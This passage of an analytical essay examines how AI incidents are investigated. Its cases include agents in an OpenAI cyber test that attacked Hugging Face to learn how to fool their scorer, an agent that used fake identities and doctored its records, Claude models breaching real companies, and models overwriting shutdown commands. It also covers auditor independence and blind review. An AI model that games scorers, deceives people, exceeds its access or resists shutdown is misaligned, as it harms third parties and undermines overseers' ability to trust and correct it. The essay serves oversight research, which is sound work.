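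Later events have weakened part of their case. In 2025 they could say that much of the evidence came from contrived stories or from models that were following instructions. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only a specified vulnerability in a specified target, and no researcher had written a story that invited them to attack another company. The evidence also goes beyond anecdotes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had analysis agents search all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct. They found between three and six, none of which told a human.

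The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that an agent in one of its own cyber tests created several fake identities and used them to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code (quoted in Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*). When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This incident is much harder to dismiss as role-play than the stock-trading story because the agent was dealing with real people.

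These incidents are better evidence of what agents do than of why they do it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked hard to deceive an automated scorer, but the searches found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to evade humans. Whether that counts as scheming depends on the definition, as Summerfield and colleagues warned.

Their advice to vary the conditions also still holds. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If that result holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on the conditions. The model could still do harm, because companies also run models without those protections.

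### Stealing answers or learning how to cheat the scorer?

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the attack on July 21, the day after it linked its agents to the break-in. It said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. It called its findings preliminary but wrote that "all evidence" pointed to this motive.

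OpenAI had written that the models inferred that Hugging Face "potentially" hosted solutions. Fortune (2026) made this sound more certain, reporting that the models had "correctly surmised" that the solutions were there.

In a passage quoted by Moody, Cotra says she thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answer keys, an obvious explanation, but then learned that they already had a general method for working out the answers. In ExploitGym, an agent proves it has broken into a program by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

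The agents already had a flag but didn't think submitting it would be enough. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag through the intended vulnerability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they had.

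The investigators had analysis agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and identify their motives, of which each agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. When the analysis agents had to pick a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

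These figures support "mainly the scorer" but not "only the scorer". The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They think the two leading motives were often hard to distinguish, since an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated that agent. The figures also depend on written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause of an action.

The agents' actions provide some independent support. Several agents set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the message board after they had submitted their own work. The scripts could have caused those agents to fail their tasks and wouldn't have helped anyone who only wanted an answer key.

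The impossible tasks help explain why the agents started cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, and even a link this strong doesn't show what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. An agent stuck on an impossible task might look for an answer or for a way to fool the scorer.

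OpenAI's later publications keep part of its first explanation. Its August 26 post calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that most agents already had the correct flag and often continued because of what they believed about the scorer. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. This could be confirmation bias, if OpenAI added the new evidence to its first explanation without revising it. Or OpenAI may have used "solution" loosely, to mean either a flag or a working method of attack.

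The distinction affects which safeguards would help. If agents want answer keys, a company can store the keys securely. That would have done little in July, because the agents could already generate the flags. Removing impossible tasks, or letting agents report them without penalty, addresses what got the agents stuck.

### When a developer expects a configuration fault

An investigator can also accept a harmless explanation too readily. Configuration faults are especially tempting explanations because they are often real and engineers know how to fix them.

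OpenAI's response before the attack may be an example. According to its technical report, a security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the server failed on July 4, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the server. It resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

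The repairs fixed real flaws but did not change the agents' tendency to look for more. OpenAI says it had not yet understood the wider implications, and that the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board. Poor communication is therefore enough to explain the decision, and confirmation bias is only a possibility.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The post describes these actions without naming a motive, and Anthropic promises to update it if the details change.

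Press reports differed in emphasis. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic attributed the incident to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the environment connected to the internet, rather than to a deliberate attempt to escape. On that account, "broke out" is misleading, because the models could get out without breaking through anything.

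But a model can leave a test by accident and then knowingly attack a real company. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, while an internal research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. The open connection explains how both models could reach real systems, but it can't by itself explain why only one stopped.

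The difference between the models might explain what happened, but so might the targets, the instructions or the strength of the clues that the systems were real. Nobody can separate these possible causes just by reading about three incidents. Anthropic could put each model in the same sealed copy of a test, give it equally clear signs that the target was real, and count how often each model stopped.

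Willison (2026), quoting Anthropic's post, reports six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. As with the 700 attackers, a rate across all runs doesn't show how the models behave once they have the opportunity. Anthropic doesn't appear to claim that the configuration fault explains everything, since it said in a statement quoted by IntelliNews that many factors contributed.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

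Intelligence agencies have a method for stopping analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, set out analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with people who hold different views.
2. List the important evidence, including evidence that one would expect to see but that is missing.
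3. Put the explanations and the evidence in a matrix, and work across each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits every explanation.
4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, and reconsider how the explanations are worded.
5. Compare the explanations by looking mainly for evidence against each one.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong.
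7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the losing ones.
8. Say what future evidence would change the conclusion.

Working across the rows is the most important part, because it makes the analyst ask whether the same evidence also fits the rival explanations. This comparison is a rougher form of the likelihood ratio. An analyst who instead works down the column for a favourite explanation will probably find plenty of evidence that fits it.

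Here is a small matrix for the Hugging Face attack. The ratings are judgements, and another analyst might change some of them.

| Observation | The agents wanted answers | They wanted to fool the scorer | They wanted access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| They used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
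| Most agents already had the correct flag | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| A leading organiser seemed to lose interest after finding no link to the test's target programs | Neutral | Fits | Counts against |

The first row doesn't help us choose between the explanations, although it is probably the most dramatic fact in the table. The second and fourth rows are evidence against the explanation that the agents wanted more access for its own sake. If they had, we would expect more interest from agents with solvable tasks, and less disappointment when the new access didn't help with the test.

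Only the third row distinguishes between the two leading explanations. Suppose agents that already had the flag would still attack with probability 0.8 if they were trying to fool the scorer, and 0.2 if they were trying to get answers. Observing such an attack would then favour the first explanation by 4 to 1.

However, this depends on what "answers" means. An agent with the flag might still want a worked example of the intended attack to convince the scorer. If these examples count as "answers", the third row no longer counts against the first explanation. Agents that had the flag and were convinced their task was impossible are then more informative, because they would not expect a worked example to exist. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that many agents were very confident that their tasks were impossible, which is a good reason to keep favouring the scorer explanation.

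The conclusion does not depend on the fourth row, which is weak evidence. That row concerns a single agent whose transcript ended soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

For the last step, an investigator could run similar agents in a sealed environment and tell them truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that want to pass should submit the flag and stop, while agents that want access for its own sake should keep going. The investigator cannot test most of the original agents this way because OpenAI decided to deactivate the main model, but GPT-5.6 Sol is still available.

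A weakness of the method is that it treats explanations as competitors, when most of the 100 agents studied had more than one motive. People using a matrix may have to choose between explanations that are all partly true, and they cannot use it to select an explanation that nobody listed.

### Does the method work?

The main trials come from intelligence analysis rather than AI incidents. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown, Lehner and Adelman (2004) asked people to judge what had caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Some participants used analysis of competing hypotheses, which reduced confirmation bias only among those without professional experience of analysis. The experiment was small, so the difference between the two groups is uncertain. The result is still discouraging, because an AI company would normally give a serious investigation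 to experienced people.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts worked on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it may make judgements less consistent and less accurate.

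The analysts skipped steps, so the trial may not have tested the method properly, but an organisation that adopts it will probably get the same incomplete version. The results give investigators little reason to trust a conclusion just because it came out of a matrix. They don't rule out a more modest use, in which investigators write down the rival explanations and look for an observation or experiment that would distinguish between them.

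### Shutdown resistance: changing the instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their machine would shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command and carried on working. The reason was disputed. One explanation was self-preservation. Another was that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority.

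Self-preservation and ambiguous instructions could each explain why a model sometimes blocks a shutdown, so reading more transcripts would not have settled which was the cause. The two explanations differ in what they predict will happen when the instructions become clearer. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first read the model's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. They then changed the prompt to say explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting.

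This is good evidence that unclear priorities contributed to Gemini's behaviour. It doesn't completely rule out self-preservation, because a model might have a weak tendency to preserve itself and still obey a clear order to stop.

The results for other models were less clear. Researchers tried increasingly firm instructions, first asking the model to "please" allow the shutdown, then saying that it must, then adding that this took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell as the wording became clearer, but some of OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for those cases, since the final instruction was hard to misread.

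*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports a much larger set of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. The strength and clarity of the instruction again affected the results, which varied greatly between models. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use for standing rules. This surprised the researchers, and it counts against the idea that models only need to know which instruction has priority.

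Some critics replied that the DeepMind test addressed the less important question. They argued that a model can resist shutdown simply because it has a task it can't finish once it is off, even if it doesn't value its own survival. This could become more dangerous as models get better at noticing obstacles. The critics are persuasive about the risk, but their argument means giving up the claim that the original behaviour revealed a general drive for self-preservation.

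BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication whose author suggests a follow-up experiment. It would keep the clarified instructions but raise the stakes of the task or make the shutdown look like a system fault, to see whether the resistance returns.

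## Independent review

People who have settled on one explanation may never run the experiment that would count against it. The usual remedy is to bring in someone who didn't form the explanation and loses nothing if it is wrong. Strictly, a review is independent only if the reviewers do not answer to or depend on the organisation they examine.

Few reviews of AI companies fully meet that standard. Independence has at least six parts, and reviewers can have some of them without the others, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face:

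| Part of independence | Who held it in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI invited METR, which contracted a Redwood researcher |
| Payment | METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in credits to run models |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the questions |
| Access | OpenAI chose which records to supply, though the investigators could ask for more |
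| Editing | The investigators wrote the text, and OpenAI could redact it and comment on drafts |
| Publication | The investigators published, on the same day as OpenAI's own report |

Payment is the least worrying of these. The credits covered the cost of reading the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were more like a loan of equipment than income. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*, and $400,000 is less than 1% of that. But METR depends on OpenAI for access to the company's next incident, and donors can't provide that.

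### What OpenAI could change in the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Almost everything the investigators had seen was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have removed most of their findings, but it did not. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

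One of those redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators' private report to OpenAI also contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company let them publish only 30 word for word. They paraphrased some of the others. They were too unsure of one passage's meaning to paraphrase it, and reported only that an agent seemed uncertain whether a new way of faking its records would work.

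OpenAI commented on drafts four times between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Showing OpenAI the drafts made sense for catching errors, since only OpenAI knew exactly how it had assembled the transcripts, but its comments on emphasis are harder to justify. A report that opens with 700 attackers gives a different impression from one that opens with a test full of impossible tasks, even if every sentence in both is true. Without the earlier drafts, readers can't judge whether OpenAI's comments changed the report's overall impression in this way.

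The investigators disclosed another influence in a footnote. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their claims and conclusions.

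This is unusually candid, and the motive is respectable, because more outside investigations would probably benefit the public. But it is still a form of dependence, since someone who hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften findings and none to sharpen them. The slanting needn't be conscious. An author who wants a gentler passage may find it easier to believe that the gentler wording is also more accurate, which is motivated confirmation bias.

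OpenAI and the investigators both published reports on August 26. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts and drew on their work for its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people had worked from different records.

### Who hires the auditor

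The best experiments on reviewers who depend on those they review come from other fields. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when firms no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where many industrial plants had to hire an approved auditor each year to measure their pollution.

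The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random. For those plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed violations at 52% of all plants. Since 93% of plants received clean reports, the probability that a plant with a clean report exceeded the limit was 0.52 / 0.93, or 56%, only three percentage points lower than the probability for all plants.

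Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

This is strong evidence that a reviewer's incentives matter, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also bears more on conflicts of interest than on confirmation bias, because the false readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest auditors with mistaken expectations would be unlikely to produce.

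An experiment on forensic experts tested something closer to confirmation bias. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sexual offenders, all from the same case files. They led some experts to believe the prosecution had hired them, and others to believe the defence had.

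The experts used two standard scales. One, the PCL-R, requires judgements about personality, such as whether the offender lacks remorse. For three of the four offenders, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side had no effect. On the other scale, the Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions, the gaps were at most about 0.4 standard deviations.

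The researchers in this experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so lawyers couldn't pick sympathetic ones, and nobody edited the experts' scores. Believing that one side had hired them, and hearing a lawyer for that side discuss the work, was still enough to shift many of the experts' judgements.

Neither experiment involved AI, but if the pattern carries over, a reviewer's lack of independence should distort a judgment about the agents' motives more than a count of messages, so judgments about motive most need protection. In a trial, the other side can hire its own expert, but AI incident investigations lack that protection. A second reviewer also can't measure an agent's motive with an instrument, the way a second engineer can remeasure the smoke from a factory chimney.

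### METR's plan

In its July 2026 outline for outside investigations, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Outsiders would ideally lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

The outside investigators would interview staff, rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower ones that could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower investigations.

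Outsiders are better protected against confirmation bias when they lead an investigation than when they review one. A reviewer usually starts with the company's explanation and the evidence the company thought relevant, much as Recchia's freelancers read GPT-4's answer before doing their own research. An outsider who leads can write down several possible explanations before reading the company's. However, an investigation led by an outsider takes longer and may miss something that any employee could have pointed out.

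METR's plan depends on companies agreeing to it. In October METR added more requests, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The private interviews could matter a great deal because employees may be reluctant to contradict the official explanation in front of a manager.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in a September 2026 essay. On October 15, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

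Six METR employees have office space and company hardware, and can use much the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

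Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level, where evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders published. METR's terms were therefore negotiated, and a less prominent evaluator might not have obtained them.

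Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

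Under Anthropic's own, looser test of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it might pass this test and still fail the letter's. The letter's test is better because a consultancy can badly want to keep a client even if it could survive without that client.

Anthropic also chose Accenture and pays it, just as companies in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment. This isn't evidence that Accenture will misreport anything, but Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by paying into a fund and letting someone else appoint the evaluator.

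UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is fair with regard to access, but banks can't choose or dismiss their inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and made the commitment voluntarily.

Working inside a company for a long time can also bias evaluators toward the staff's explanations. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The evaluators will learn a lot this way, including which explanations the staff already believe.

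### Better terms and more redactions

METR's agreements with companies in 2026 varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) two weeks later under better terms.

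| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact non-public information and comment on drafts | Important redactions, and edits to emphasis and tone |
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Review and edit the summary | That METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
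| Review of the automated R&D section, November | Redact non-public information | Whether findings depended on redacted information |

The October review, which Anthropic could have blocked, had no redactions. Anthropic heavily redacted a longer METR report that appeared alongside the November review and covered how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

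The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence, and METR was not necessarily less independent in November. Jurkovic and colleagues based their earlier review solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and they describe it as fairly lightweight. The November work took 11 weeks and drew on interviews and extensive unpublished data, so it contained far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR's right to say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence is more useful than the number of redactions, because readers then know which conclusions they must take on trust.

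The November review also shows that a reviewer who relies on a company's goodwill can still disagree with it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Tom's Guide reported in October that METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this inquiry is separate from the November report. METR's list of updates showed no report on the incidents by November 5, but the list also leaves out the Hugging Face report, so this is weak evidence that none had been published.

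### Why companies want secrecy

Anthropic says it keeps some safety evidence private because malicious people could use it and because some of it is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, cited commercial sensitivity when he defended the November redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

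McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but nobody outside can test it, because Anthropic removed the evidence that would show whether a redaction was necessary. A company can hide damaging evidence for an honest commercial reason. One source told Reuters that the same facts are often both valuable trade secrets and important for judging a model's risks.

Fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

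### An investigator with legal powers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a law that would let investigators see confidential evidence without letting them publish it. Their proposal appeared in a September 2026 Guardian article, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States.

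The new body could compel companies to hand over documents and testify. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clearly defined triggers, limit them to the incident, legally protect some confidential information, and put a single agency in charge.

The NTSB's rules require aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records. In the Hugging Face case, an agency with similar powers might have been able to order OpenAI to let investigators run experiments, under secure conditions, on the unreleased model the company had deactivated.

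If an investigation were limited to "the incident", somebody would still have to decide whether the incident began with the attack in July or with the message boards in May. But under the proposal, someone who doesn't work for OpenAI would make that decision.

Even an investigator with legal powers needs help from the people who built the system. The NTSB lets aircraft manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, because they know the equipment best, but keeps them out of the analysis of the cause. Legal powers might also make some employees more guarded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but they might say less if a lawyer had to approve every answer.

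Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue more strongly for outside oversight. They write that the public knows about the hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. This is partly wrong, because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But a victim sees only the attacks that reach it, and Hugging Face could not have reconstructed the agents' reasoning from its own servers.

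Members of Congress have also proposed laws on regular audits. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of six House members introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which licensed private verifiers would report to a government AI centre at least twice a year.

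A licensed auditor may still lack independence. In Gujarat, government-approved auditors missed most of the violations while the plants chose and paid them. Anyone assessing these bills should therefore check who would select each auditor and where the fee would come from.

US measures in place by early November 2026 were mostly voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry. The administration had also created an oversight body called the Super Intelligence Force.

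In October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had sent a false tip to police about a murder and submitted 20 visa applications, the administration told AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents and fix the problems. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* quotes the Force's statement. It repeats Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped without mentioning any check of its own.

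### Outsiders have expectations too

A reviewer who is independent of the company can still expect a particular answer. METR and Redwood study the dangers of advanced AI, so their staff may be quicker than most people to see a threat in an ambiguous transcript. In the Hugging Face investigation, they also had a reason to be lenient toward OpenAI. These two influences may not have cancelled out, because the first might affect how the investigators read the agents' motives and the second how they described the company's conduct.

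Confirmation bias is unlikely to explain a result that surprised the people who found it, though they could still have made other mistakes. METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, according to thezvi. Yet its November report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

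The shortage of qualified reviewers makes shared expectations harder to detect. The Washington Examiner article credits the strongest independent work to a few small groups, naming METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR alone examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its May 2026 risk report. If its researchers tend to misread a certain kind of behaviour, they may misread it at all four companies, and the matching results will look like confirmation. A second group with different assumptions would be a better check than more work by METR. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which knows what an attack by AI agents looks like to the victim but may therefore expect the worst.

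The small groups that conduct independent reviews depend on whatever access they can negotiate with companies. A group that rejects a company's terms keeps its freedom but may see nothing, so outsiders have good reason to accept imperfect terms. Reviewers who accept can see a great deal, but they then have access to lose. Legal powers to obtain access would therefore help more than a stricter code of conduct for evaluators.

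Even independent reviewers need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator at an AI company therefore has to rely much more on judgement than an auditor in Gujarat, who could compare a reading with a legal limit. The forensic experts showed the most bias towards the side that had hired them when their work relied more on judgement.

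Cotra proposes publishing the evidence itself, so that people don't have to rely on judgements they can't inspect. Readers with different expectations could then look for what the reviewers missed. For the Hugging Face attack, they can currently read 30 verbatim passages of reasoning from about 1,300 transcripts.

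## Blind assessment

Blind assessment means judging evidence without information that could lead a reviewer to expect a particular answer. For example, a reviewer might read an agent's transcript without knowing which company built the model or whether anyone was harmed. Even reviewers from outside a company who have no stake in the answer may expect a particular one.

### What to hide from a reviewer

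Before the review, someone who won't be judging the evidence removes the information from the records. Each omission prevents a different expectation:

| Hidden from the reviewer | Expectation this prevents |
|---|---|
| The model's name | A model with a bad reputation has misbehaved again, or a trusted one made an honest mistake |
| The developer | A company known for carelessness has been careless |
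| The test condition | Runs with the safeguards off will contain more harm |
| The outcome | An action that ended in disaster must have been reckless or deliberate |
| Other people's verdicts | A transcript that a colleague flagged must contain something bad |
| The favoured explanation | Ambiguous remarks will fit the theory the team is already working on |

The organisers can also hide who is paying for the review, because the forensic experts in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment tended to favour the side they thought had hired them.

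The test condition is often the easiest information to hide from a judge. For example, a developer checking whether new safety training has reduced harmful answers can remove the labels from the old and new models' answers and shuffle them together. A judge who hopes the training worked then can't knowingly favour the new model.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false labels for which model wrote a text shifted AI judges' preference scores by up to 50 percentage points and their quality ratings by up to 12. The label "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the text, and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

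### Fingerprint examiners who contradicted themselves

Most of the evidence on blinding comes from forensic science and medicine, and none of the experiments in this part or the next two involved AI. The best-known forensic experiment grew out of a mistake by the FBI, which matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent man. Several other examiners had checked the match and agreed.

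*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had judged a clear match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

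A colleague then gave each expert their old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints. One expert again called the pair a match. Three now said it definitely wasn't, and one said there was too little information to decide.

With only five people, the result is compatible with anywhere from about 28% to more than 99% of such experts changing their minds. The experiment also had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without a story, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. Anyone who believed the story had good reason to think that the prints didn't match, so the experiment tested whether experts can set aside a belief when told to, and most of these five couldn't.

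Weaker hints seem to have a smaller effect. Dror and Charlton later tested six fingerprint examiners using more ordinary context, according to slides from the US National Academies. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* quotes a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

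Dror and colleagues found that an emotional story made students more likely to see a match between fingerprints, but only when the prints were unclear. If the same is true of AI transcripts, blinding will matter little when an agent openly writes that it is using a stolen password, and more when it writes "no need to mention this", which could be concealment or a wish to be brief.

### Doctors who knew which treatment a patient had

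Medicine has much larger studies. For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same result, such as whether a wound had healed. Only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. This design is better than comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may differ in many other ways.

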